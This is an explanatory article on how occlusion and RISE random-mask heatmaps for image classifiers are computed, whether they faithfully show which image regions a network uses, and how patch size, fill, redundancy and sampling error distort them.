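# Occlusion and random-mask heatmaps for image classifiers, and whether they show what the network uses

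## What a heatmap claims about an image classifier

Occlusion maps and random-mask maps are pictures that show which parts of a photograph affect the output of an image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into classes such as "cow" or "sheep". To make an occlusion map, a researcher covers one patch of the photograph at a time, runs the classifier again and colours the patch by how much the score changed. To make a random-mask map, the researcher hides many random combinations of patches and combines the scores. Both are types of heatmap, also called saliency or attribution maps, which researchers have used since the early 2010s to look for the evidence behind a neural network's answer. People tend to read a heatmap as a claim that the network used the highlighted regions and not the others. Judging that claim requires knowing what "used" means and how to check it.

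### Scores, logits and probabilities

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixels, usually with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, and outputs one number for each class on a fixed list. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs to recognise 1,000 classes. Training adjusts the network's weights to make its outputs match the labels. The network can learn to use any pattern in the photographs that helps with this, whether or not a person would consider that pattern part of what the label means.

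The final layer produces a logit for each class, a raw value that can be positive or negative and of any size. A function named softmax then converts the logits into probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

A classifier score is the number a network outputs for a class given an image. It can be either a logit or a probability, and the choice can change the heatmap. Suppose the logits are 5 for cow, 3 for sheep and 1 for tractor, which makes the probability of cow 0.87. If covering a fence post lowers the sheep logit from 3 to 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the probability of cow rises to 0.96. A heatmap of probabilities then marks the post as evidence against "cow", while a heatmap of cow logits shows no effect there. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used logits for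 much this reason, since a probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fell.

A logit map will mark a region as important if it raises every class's logit by the same amount, even though the region doesn't affect which class the network predicts. Lerma and Lucas (2023) show in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that such a uniform increase leaves every probability unchanged. Their argument concerns gradients, but the same arithmetic applies to covered patches. They generally favour probabilities, except for methods whose gradients shrink towards zero once a probability is close to 1. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice between logits and probabilities as still debated and notes that most methods use the logit.

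Most studies of these maps use one of two network designs. A convolutional network applies small filters across the picture in successive layers, so each early unit responds only to a small neighbourhood. A vision transformer, presented in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts the picture into patches and uses attention weights to combine information from all of them, starting in the first layer.

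### Where the colours come from

A heatmap gives each pixel or patch a number for its importance to one classifier score. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, write this as $h_p = \mathcal{H}(x, f, p)$, where the value at pixel $p$ depends on the image $x$ and on the function $f$ that the network computes for the class. The same image therefore has a different map for each class. In their example of a handwritten 3, the map for the class "9" marks the blank paper at the upper left, where a 9 would have a stroke to close its loop, as evidence against "9", and the blank paper at the lower left as evidence for it.

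Some methods treat the network as a black box, altering the picture and recording the output. Each number on an occlusion map is therefore a measured difference between two outputs. These methods are slow and somewhat arbitrary. Bau (2024), in the teaching text *Salience Maps*, counts hundreds of runs of the network for a single picture and points out that nothing dictates using a grey square rather than a circle or a blur.

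Other methods compute heatmaps from the network's internal values. The simplest use the gradient, the rate at which the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes it for all pixels. Samek and colleagues object that the gradient identifies which small changes would make a picture more or less like a car, rather than what in the picture is evidence for a car now. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the grids of filter responses in the last convolutional layer, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class's logit with respect to it, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part. The result is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the widely used VGG network, but it needs only one forward pass and a partial backward pass.

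### Three meanings of "the network uses this region"

The most literal meaning of a highlighted region is that removing it lowers the score. An occlusion map measures exactly this, for one photograph and one fill (whatever replaces the hidden pixels). A second meaning is that the region is enough by itself, so the score stays high when everything else is hidden. A third is that the network would fail on new images that lack whatever the region contains.

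A region can be sufficient for a high score even if covering it barely lowers the score. Suppose a network gives a high "cow" score whenever it sees either a cow or a meadow. In a photo of a cow in a meadow, the score stays high when either one is covered because the other is still visible. An occlusion map with patches large enough to hide either one could therefore be almost blank, although the network responds strongly to both.

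Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define when a set of pixels is sufficient or necessary for a classification. A set is sufficient if the network still picks the original class when those pixels keep their values and a constant replaces all the others. A set is necessary if replacing only those pixels changes the class. In both cases they look for a minimal set, one that would lose this property if any pixel were removed. Computing such sets exactly is intractable, so they approximate them by ranking pixels and adding them in order.

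Across three networks and three collections of photographs, the sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image on average. These sets keep the class but can lose most of its probability, so their size alone doesn't show how much of the image the network uses. For one photograph of a washbasin, the right class had a probability of 0.6. The sufficient set kept the class with a probability of only 0.04, and getting back to 0.6 took 82% of the image. On average, matching the original probability took about 53% of the image, so keeping the probability can take ten or more times the area needed to keep the class.

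Showing a classifier more of the picture does not always help. Kelly and Chockler give an example in which a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybird is classified as "ladybug", adding a few more pixels changes the answer to "eft" (a young newt), and the whole photograph is classified as "ladybug" again. The importance of a pixel depends on which others are visible, and a map with one number per pixel cannot show that. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) accordingly scores popular heatmap methods twice, once for how well their highest-scoring pixels form a small sufficient set and once for how well they form a small necessary set.

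Failure on new images is harder to test for, because covering parts of one photograph can't show whether it will happen. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than chance when the shapes switched corners, because it had learned location instead of shape. A heatmap of one training picture could put all its heat on the star, whose pixels did matter, without showing that they mattered because of their location.

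Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured the effect on real photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. Their network misclassified 19% of images from the locations it had trained on and 41% from new locations in the same region. The background may not explain the whole gap, because the error still more than doubled, from 8% to 20%, when they cropped each picture to a box around the animal, removing most of the scenery. Lighting, camera type and the background left in the box may all contribute, and the experiment does not separate them.

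Much of the confusion about heatmaps comes from measuring one of these things and reporting another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics behind such methods, traces their known failures to the same mistake of using a method to answer a question it was not designed to answer.

### A cow on grass

A classifier might give a photograph of a cow in a meadow a high score for "cow". If nearly every cow in the training data stood on grass, the network could use grass as a shortcut, a feature that occurs with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. A network that has learned "grass" will do well on ordinary test photographs, because the cows in those stand on grass too. Geirhos and colleagues characterize shortcuts as rules that pass the standard test but fail when conditions change.

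There is some evidence that image classifiers rely on grass to recognize cows. Beery and colleagues published output from a commercial tagging service that gave both "cow" and "grass" a score of 0.99 for cattle on an alpine pasture, but left "cow" out of its top five labels for two photographs of cattle by the sea. Three photographs are too few to show how common the problem is. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) shows the same pattern in a research network, which classified a cow on grass correctly but did poorly on a cow at home.

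Now someone makes a heatmap of the meadow photograph. A heatmap is faithful if it marks what changes the network's output, and plausible if it marks what a person would expect. The terms come from work on language, where Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers were running the two together. With one cow and one meadow there are four cases:

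| | The cow drives the score | The grass drives the score |
|---|---|---|
| **The map marks the cow** | faithful and plausible | plausible, not faithful |
| **The map marks the grass** | neither | faithful, not plausible |

The case at the top right is the most harmful because nobody has a reason to look further. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the program made the prediction.

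The bottom row is the hardest to interpret. A map that marks the grass instead of the cow looks wrong, but it may correctly show what a badly trained network uses. Samek and colleagues insisted early on that a heatmap "always represents the classifier's view" and need not match human intuition or fall on the object at all. But the same map may also be wrong, because the network may in fact respond to the cow. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) states that when a heatmap looks wrong to someone who knows the subject, it is impossible to tell whether the problem is the method or what the network learned.

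A heatmap can highlight parts of an image that the network doesn't use, as Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) show in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They took a VGG-type classifier and permanently set to zero the weights that carry information from the lower part of the image to the final layers, so the bottom 24% of every image could not affect the output. The network still had the right class among its top five 87% of the time. Grad-CAM and most of its relatives highlighted the unused strip because they apply a single weight to each whole grid of filter responses, including the parts that later layers don't use. An occlusion map would be blank there, since covering a patch inside the strip doesn't change the output. Measuring outputs directly avoids this error, but it doesn't prevent errors introduced by the covering itself.

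Some networks rely on shortcuts that aren't confined to one part of an image. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, trained a detector of AI-generated product photographs that scored 0.9999 on held-out data, where 1 is perfect. When they saved the generated test images in the file format of the real ones, the score dropped to 0.7254. The detector had mostly learned to recognise file formats. Compression leaves traces across the entire frame, so there is no single region for a heatmap to mark, and a well-defined hot spot on such a network's map would be misleading even if it looked sensible.

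People who rate heatmaps by eye measure plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg stress, not faithfulness, which is whether the map shows what the network uses. Automatic scores that reward a map for landing on the object also measure plausibility. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) recounts how one gradient-type method did well at pointing to objects although its maps tended to follow strong edges and need not have depended on the classification at all. It did well because objects usually have strong edges. Evidence from outside the map can help, such as photographs of cows on beaches or an intervention on the region the map marks. Kuturin and colleagues treat a map as a claim about causes and accept it only if deleting the marked region moves the detector's logit more than deleting the region marked by a map made without the detector. They regard passing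 this test as necessary but not sufficient. Researchers who study text models have argued over the same distinction for years, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

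## Covering one patch at a time

Anyone who can run a network and read its scores can make an occlusion map. The three settings to choose are the size of the patch, the stride (how many pixels the patch moves between positions) and the fill. The steps are then:

1. Run the network on the whole image and record the score for the class of interest.
2. Put the patch in the top left corner, replace the pixels under it with the fill and run the network again.
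3. Subtract the new score from the original score and store the difference for that position.
4. Move the patch by one stride and repeat steps 2 and 3 until it has visited every position, row by row.
5. Colour the grid of differences and enlarge it to the size of the image.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, a study of how much heatmaps depend on their settings, write the procedure as

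$$\bar{x}_i = x \odot (1 - m_i) + z \odot m_i, \qquad a_i = f(x) - f(\bar{x}_i)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $z$ is an image made of the fill, and $m_i$ is a mask that equals 1 under the patch at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The score fell if $a_i$ is positive, so the patch hid evidence for the class, and rose if $a_i$ is negative.

For an image $d$ pixels wide, a patch $p$ pixels wide and a stride of $s$, the patch fits in $\lfloor (d-p)/s + 1 \rfloor$ positions along each side. A 224-pixel image with a 64-pixel patch and a stride of 8 gives 160/8 + 1 = 21 positions, which means 21 × 21 = 441 runs of the network, plus one for the untouched image. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used these settings when they compared the sliding patch with their random-mask method. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using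 generative models* (2019) used a 29-pixel patch with a stride of 3 because moving the patch one pixel at a time was too slow. Those settings take 66 × 66 = 4,356 runs. With the 64-pixel patch, a one-pixel stride would take 25,921 runs.

Patch size limits the map's detail far more than stride does. A smaller stride makes the map smoother but adds little detail, because neighbouring cells mostly repeat the same measurement. At a stride of 8, for example, a 64-pixel patch still hides seven eighths of the pixels it hid one step before.

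The colours and borders of these heatmaps can mislead readers. Fleuret's lecture notes, *Visualizing the processing in the input*, use red where covering lowers the score and blue where it raises it, while Selvaraju and colleagues reverse these colours. At the border, the centre of a 64-pixel patch never comes closer than 32 pixels to the edge of the image, so stretching the 21 by 21 grid over the whole image draws the outermost values roughly 30 pixels too far out. Selvaraju and colleagues avoid this by padding the image with zeros, which lets the patch hang over the edge.

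### Three photographs

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, asked whether a classifier is "truly identifying the location of the object in the image" or just using its surroundings. Their eight-layer network had learned 1,000 classes from 1.3 million labelled ImageNet photographs. They slid a grey square, whose size they don't give, over three test photographs and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position of the square, so low values mark the important places. A second map shows which class had the highest probability for each position.

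The first photograph shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The top class stayed "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but became "tennis ball" when the square hid the face and left the ball in view. The second map therefore shows which evidence determines the top class once the main evidence is hidden, which a map of drops does not show.

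In the second photograph, the correct class is "car wheel", so the rest of the car counts as surroundings. Zeiler and Fergus also recorded how the square affected the strongest grid of filter responses in the fifth layer. That grid responded to text on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside the network is therefore a poor guide to what the output depends on.

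The third photograph shows an Afghan hound among people. The strongest grid responded to the people's faces, but the probability of "Afghan hound" fell most when the square covered the dog. The network was much less confident about this photograph. The colour scale for the correct class reaches only about 0.25, and Zeiler and Fergus list ten different top classes across the square's positions, including "mortarboard", "academic gown" and "ice lolly". *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) cites the confusion with "ice lolly" as a sign that the network needs further investigation.

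Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the examples "clearly show" the network localizing objects, and in the published version they wrote that it "is not just using broad scene context". The second wording is safer. In these three photographs, covering the object did more damage than covering the scenery, which rules out a network that ignores objects. These results don't show how often the network relies on objects, or that it ignores scenery when the object is visible. The photographs were examples for a figure, and Zeiler and Fergus give no rule for how they picked them. Even in a random sample, three successes out of three would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as low as 37%.

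The same paper also contains evidence on the other side. One of the fifth-layer feature maps that Zeiler and Fergus display responded to grass in the background and not to the objects in front of it. Fleuret's notes report a similar result for a later network, VGG19. With a 32-pixel patch, the head mattered most for a labrador and the ears for an elephant, but for a penguin the ice mattered a lot and the penguin itself did not. A single image, whether of the penguin or the Pomeranian, isn't enough to show what a network generally uses.

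Zeiler and Fergus ran another covering experiment, with randomly placed patches as a control. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of each face, such as the left eye. For every dog they computed the change in a layer's responses, kept only the signs of the change, and measured how much the signs disagreed between dogs. In the fifth layer the disagreement was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for random patches. Covering an eye therefore had a more consistent effect across dogs than covering a random part of the image. By the seventh layer the gap had almost disappeared, with 0.068 and 0.069 for the face parts and 0.073 for random patches.

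### Patches of random pixels

The covering procedure works for any number that a network computes, including the response of a single unit. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used it to find out what activates the units of two networks with the same design. One was trained to recognize ImageNet's object classes. The other was trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery, without labels for the objects in them.

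Zhou and colleagues searched a pool of 200,000 images for those that produced the strongest responses in each unit. They made about 5,000 copies of each selected image, each with an 11 by 11 patch of random pixel values in a different place on a grid with a stride of 3. They ran all the copies through the network and recorded how much the unit's response differed from its response to the original. This produced a "discrepancy map" for each image, which is an occlusion map for a unit instead of a class.

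A unit can respond to a lamp on the left of one photograph and on the right of another, so averaging the maps directly would blur the result. Zhou and colleagues first centred each map on the place where the unit had responded most strongly. The average then estimates the unit's receptive field, the region of the image that affects it.

In the last convolutional stage, the measured regions were much smaller than the networks' wiring allows. A unit there can in principle respond to anything in a square 195 pixels wide, but the measured width averaged 72 pixels in the scene network and 70 in the object network. In the first stage, the measured width was 18 pixels out of a possible 19.

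Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain why the patch is filled with random pixels. Convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges, so a plain grey square may add features that weren't in the photograph. Random values reduce this risk but don't remove it, and the choice of fill can change a heatmap considerably.

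The receptive field shows how large a region matters to a unit, but not what the unit responds to. To find that out, Zhou and colleagues cut out the regions that activated each unit most. They showed 60 of these cut-outs at a time to paid online workers, who named the common theme and marked the pictures that didn't fit. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage of the scene network, 15 responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, with units in the same category responding to different types or scales. Another 115 did not detect objects. In the object network, 15 units responded to dogs, which are common among ImageNet's classes.

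The scene network's units also tended to detect objects that help tell scenes apart. The number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most informative one for a scene category, but at only 0.54 with how often the object appeared. This is good evidence that the network learned to detect objects without labels for them. It is weaker evidence about what the network used to classify any particular image. In Zeiler and Fergus's car example, a unit did detect the text on the car, but the text mattered less to the classification than the wheel.

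### When one part can stand in for another

Covering one patch at a time has a blind spot that no choice of fill can cure. Take a toy classifier for images made of four patches: a cow's head, its tail, some grass and some sky. Its score for "cow" is

$$f = 0.1 + 0.6\,[\text{head or tail visible}] + 0.3\,[\text{grass visible}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The sky has no effect. With all four patches visible, the score is 1.0.

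| Covered | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 1.0 | 0 |
| Tail | 1.0 | 0 |
| Grass | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Sky | 1.0 | 0 |
| Head and tail together | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The first four rows make up the occlusion map, and only the grass is highlighted. A reader would conclude that the classifier recognises cows by the meadow, although the animal adds twice as much to the score as the grass does. The map's numbers are all correct, but the head and the tail are redundant, like the cow and the meadow in the earlier example, because either one alone is enough to produce the animal's contribution to the score.

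The notation of *Local Additive Feature Attribution* helps to show what the map leaves out. Let $N$ be the set of all patches and $v(S)$ the score when only the patches in the set $S$ are visible. The occlusion value of patch $i$ is then

$$a_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The formula compares the full image only with images that lack one patch. Four patches can be visible or hidden in 16 combinations, and the occlusion map uses five of them. It leaves out the combination with both head and tail hidden, which would show the animal's importance.

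The opposite error occurs when the network needs several parts at once. Suppose the toy classifier adds its 0.6 only if the head and the tail are both visible. Covering either one now lowers the score by 0.6, so the drops are 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. They add up to 1.5, although the full image scores only 0.9 higher than a fully covered one. In the original version, the drops added up to 0.3. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses "completeness" to mean that a heatmap's values sum to the difference between the score and its baseline. Occlusion maps lack this property in general, so their values don't divide the score into shares.

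A quick way to check for these problems is to cover the image one patch at a time, using patches that don't overlap, and compare the sum of the drops with the drop from covering the whole image. A much smaller sum suggests redundancy, and a much larger one suggests parts that work only together. The result is only a hint, because the two effects can cancel out and a fully covered image is unlike anything the network saw in training.

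Removing parts one after another, without putting them back, can also uncover redundancy. Zhou and colleagues did this with the scene network in a separate experiment. They repeatedly removed the segment whose loss lowered the correct score least, and stopped when the network's answer changed. In bedroom images, the remaining segments included the bed in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and a window in 21%. In the toy example, this procedure could remove the head first without lowering the score. Removing the tail would then lower the score by 0.6, so the tail would be removed after the grass. The procedure could equally remove the tail first and keep the head. It therefore finds one part that is enough, but the choice of part is arbitrary because the head and tail are tied at the start.

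Real networks show a good deal of redundancy. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divides each photograph into a seven-by-seven grid of patches and searches for minimal combinations that are sufficient to preserve the network's confidence as well as its answer. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports such a search on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, requiring each combination to keep at least 90% of the original confidence. About 30% of the photographs had more than one such combination when any two could share at most one patch.

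That figure can't be read directly as the share of occlusion maps that mislead. Covering one of two sufficient regions usually leaves the score high, but not always, since visible pixels can also count against a class, as in Kelly and Chockler's ladybird photograph. The count also depends on how an explanation is defined. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) calls the patch search "liberal" in what it accepts as an explanation, because it can return thousands for a single image. The paper still agrees that many different parts of a peacock are enough for the label "peacock", and that a method that returns only one explanation can miss an error that another explanation would expose.

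### How large the patch should be

Based on the last row of the toy table, a partial remedy is to use a patch large enough to cover the head and tail together. Suppose the four patches lie in a row in the order sky, head, tail, grass, and the covering patch is two patches wide. Its three positions give drops of 0, 0.6 and 0.3. The animal now shows up as the most important part, but the map is blurrier. The 0.3 comes from covering both tail and grass, and the map doesn't show that the grass alone caused it.

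Bansal and colleagues showed how patch size affects the map, using a tennis ball on a blank background of 224 by 224 pixels and patches 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels wide. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, the maps for the three smallest patches were blank, because enough of the ball always stayed visible for the network to recognise it. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the marked area grew with the patch and became larger than the ball, because a larger patch can cover the ball from more positions. A 53-pixel patch hides the whole of a 19-pixel ball from 35 neighbouring positions along each axis, and touches it from 71. The marked area will therefore be between 35 and 71 pixels wide, depending on how much of the ball the patch must hide before the score falls.

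The same thing happens with ordinary photographs. For a picture of a white fence that fills much of the frame, even the 53-pixel patch barely changed the score, so the map was almost empty. Like the toy cow, the fence has parts that can replace each other, but it has many more of them. An empty occlusion map may therefore mean that the evidence is spread across the image.

Bansal and colleagues measured the effect of patch size on maps of 1,735 ImageNet photographs for four networks. They compared the map from a 29-pixel patch with those from the other four sizes. The average structural similarity, where 1 means identical, ranged from 0.62 to 0.82 across the networks. The sliding-patch maps were more sensitive to patch size than maps from the two gradient or blurring methods in the comparison were to their own settings. Changing a 53-pixel patch by one pixel either way left the maps nearly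 the same, with similarities between 0.92 and 0.99, but their accuracy in locating the object was less stable. For one standard network, the localization error averaged 0.46 across those three sizes, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

Very small patches change the kind of evidence a map picks up. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) varied the patch size on a photograph of an elephant, replacing the hidden pixels with plausible values sampled from their surroundings. Removing even a single pixel had a measurable effect, and the most relevant pixels lay along the elephant's outline. At that size, it was hard to interpret whether a pixel counted for or against the class. The maps for larger patches were not just averages of the maps for smaller ones. The toy example shows why they can't be, since hiding the head or the tail alone causes no drop, but hiding both causes a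 drop of 0.6.

In an appendix to the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues compare occlusion maps of one photograph for the class "tiger cat", made with masks 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels wide. They judge 35 pixels a good trade-off between sharp results and a smooth appearance. This is a reasonable way to choose an illustration, but a map can look sharp and smooth while missing a redundant part. The best size may also be different for other subjects, such as a fence or a distant bird.

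The choice matters more when occlusion maps serve as a standard for judging other methods. Selvaraju and colleagues also used them this way. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation with occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 to 0.220 for three earlier methods, and they took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful. Grad-CAM's correlation is the highest, but all four are low, and the standard has the blind spot described above. For the toy classifier, a heatmap that correctly gave the head and the tail the highest values would score worse than one that marked only the grass, because it would agree poorly with the occlusion map.

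Making maps at several patch sizes helps, though it requires a full set of runs for each size. It doesn't help when the redundant parts are far apart, because a square that covers both the head and the tail of a cow also covers the body and much of the meadow. Hiding only the head and tail requires covering two separate patches at once. A grid of 49 patches has 1,176 pairs, 18,424 triples and about 563 trillion combinations in total, so methods that hide many patches at once have to test only a sample.

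## Averaging over thousands of random masks

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), the random-mask method of Petsiuk and colleagues, hides about half of a photograph at random, records the score, and repeats this thousands of times with new random masks. A pixel's value on the map is the average score of the runs in which that pixel was visible. Some of the masks hide the toy cow's head and tail together, so the average includes cases that an occlusion map leaves out.

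### From an average to a sum of masks

Let $f(I)$ be the score of image $I$, and let $M$ be a random mask that equals 1 at visible pixels and 0 at hidden ones. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of pixel $\lambda$ as the expected score given that the pixel is visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\,]$$

An expected value is a sum over all possible masks $m$, each score multiplied by the mask's probability:

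$$S(\lambda) = \sum_m f(I \odot m)\, \frac{P[M = m,\ M(\lambda) = 1]}{P[M(\lambda) = 1]}$$

The probability in the numerator equals $P[M = m]$ if the mask $m$ shows the pixel, and 0 if it hides the pixel. It is therefore the same as $m(\lambda)\,P[M = m]$, which gives

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{P[M(\lambda) = 1]} \sum_m f(I \odot m)\; m(\lambda)\; P[M = m]$$

In this form the whole map is a weighted sum of masks, with the scores as weights. The sum has far too many terms to compute, so RISE draws $N$ masks at random and estimates it. If $p$ is the chance that a pixel is visible, the estimate is

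$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{pN} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\; M_i(\lambda)$$

A program multiplies each mask by the score it produced, adds up the results and divides by $pN$. Masks that leave important parts visible get higher scores and so count for more. Each run outputs a score for every class, so one set of runs is enough to make a map for each class.

### How RISE draws its masks

For an image 224 pixels wide, Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask in three steps:

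1. Fill a 7 by 7 grid with ones and zeros, each with probability 0.5.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly from each cell to the next.
3. Cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels, shifted by a random amount of up to 32 pixels in each direction.

The shift keeps the cells from falling in the same places every time. The blending gives the mask values between 0 and 1, which dims many pixels instead of fully hiding them. The estimate then weights each score by how visible the pixel was. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that RISE's value for a pixel is exactly the mean score with that pixel visible only if one ignores this enlargement step.

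Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons not to hide each pixel independently, though that would be simpler. First, a slight change in pixel values can shift a network's score a lot, so fine speckle might alter the score for reasons unrelated to what it hides. Second, there would be $2^{50{,}176}$ possible masks instead of $2^{49}$, and they argue that a larger set of masks needs a larger sample.

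The second reason needs a qualification, because the error of an average doesn't depend on how many masks exist. Masking each pixel independently is a problem because it shrinks the effect being measured. A cow's head that covers 900 pixels would lose about half of them in every run, give or take 2%, and practically no mask would hide the whole head. All the masked pictures would look like the same speckled photograph, so we could learn little about the head from their scores. Cells about 37 pixels wide can hide a whole part at once, but the resulting map cannot show much detail below that size.

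### An ignored region is not zero

The first toy classifier from the previous section shows how to read the numbers. Its score is 0.1, plus 0.6 if the head or tail is visible, plus 0.3 if the grass is visible. Suppose each patch is visible half the time, independently of the others. When the head is visible, the score always includes the 0.6 and includes the grass's 0.3 half the time, so the mean is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.85. When the grass is visible, the score always includes the 0.3, and at least one of the head and tail is visible three quarters of the time, so the mean is also 0.1 + 0.45 + 0.3 = 0.85.

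| Patch | Mean score when visible | Mean score when hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| Tail | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| Grass | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| Sky | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

The first column of numbers is the RISE map. It marks the head and the tail, which the occlusion map missed. But the sky has a value of 0.70, although the classifier ignores it. This value is the average score of all the masked pictures, and any region the classifier ignores will have the same value.

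*Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) shows the resulting problem with two RISE maps. The values on one run from 0.016 to 0.023, and on the other from 0.375 to 0.550, so no fixed threshold separates important pixels from irrelevant ones. Hatakeyama and colleagues subtract from each pixel's value the mean score when that pixel is hidden, which produces the last column of the table. They prove that a pixel gets exactly 0 if hiding it never changes the score, whatever else is hidden. Positive values then mark evidence for the class and negative values evidence against it.

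The subtraction doesn't change the order of the pixels. If $\mu$ is the average score over all masks, the difference equals $(S(\lambda) - \mu)/(1 - p)$, which shifts and stretches all the original map's values by the same amounts. It does give the map a meaningful zero. Suppose the toy picture also contained a sheep that lowered the "cow" score by 0.3 whenever it was visible. The sheep's value would be as far below the sky's as the head's is above it. On a colour scale stretched from the lowest value to the highest, the sky would get the middle colour and look moderately important.

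Programs called RISE differ on this point. The original formula leaves the offset in, but *RISEStack*, an open-source implementation in xaitk-saliency, uses the corrected version by default. Readers need to know which version made a map to tell whether moderate values in the background matter.

### How large the sampling error is

Two RISE maps of the same photograph differ because they come from different random masks. To find out by how much, let $m$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the score over the masks that show a given pixel. One run contributes $X = f(I \odot M)\,M(\lambda)/p$ to the estimate. The mean of $X$ is $m$. Treating masks as strictly on or off, $M(\lambda)^2 = M(\lambda)$, so the mean of $X^2$ is $(s^2 + m^2)/p$. The variance of an average over $N$ independent runs is therefore

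$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{s^2 + m^2}{p} - m^2\right]$$

With $m = 0.5$, $s = 0.3$, $p = 0.5$ and $N = 8{,}000$, the variance is 0.43/8,000, so the standard error is about 0.007.

More than half of that variance comes from chance differences in how often each pixel is visible, not from the photograph. A pixel is visible in 4,000 of the 8,000 masks on average, but the actual count is typically about 45 higher or lower, and the formula divides by 4,000 for every pixel. A pixel visible in 4,045 masks gets a value about 1% too high, so even a classifier that gave every picture a score of 0.5 would produce a mottled map.

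Dividing by the number of masks that actually showed the pixel removes this part of the error. The variance is then about

$$\frac{s^2}{pN}$$

which gives a standard error of about 0.005 for the same numbers. The improvement needs no extra runs.

The choice of divisor matters even more for the version with a meaningful zero. Hatakeyama and colleagues' formula also divides by expected counts. If the scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 whether the pixel is visible or hidden, the standard error is 0.013. Dividing by the actual counts reduces it to 0.007. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for explaining weather forecasts, achieves this by subtracting the average score from each score and the average mask from each mask before multiplying the two. For on-or-off masks, this is the same as comparing the two actual averages.

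All these errors are proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving them takes four times as many runs. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. They chose both numbers empirically and gave no rule for other networks. By the first formula, using 4,000 masks would raise the standard error in the example from 0.007 to 0.010.

### Background heat from too few masks

Sampling errors on a RISE map form soft blobs about as wide as a grid cell, rather than random dots, and these blobs look much like real findings. This happens because neighbouring pixels are visible in nearly the same masks, so they share nearly the same error.

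A 7 by 7 grid has roughly 49 separate places where such a blob could appear. The largest of 49 random errors is typically a little over two standard errors, or about 0.016 in the example above. An error of that size would hardly show in the toy map, where the head is 0.15 higher than the sky. But if the object were only 0.02 higher than its surroundings, the brightest spot in the background could look nearly as bright as the object.

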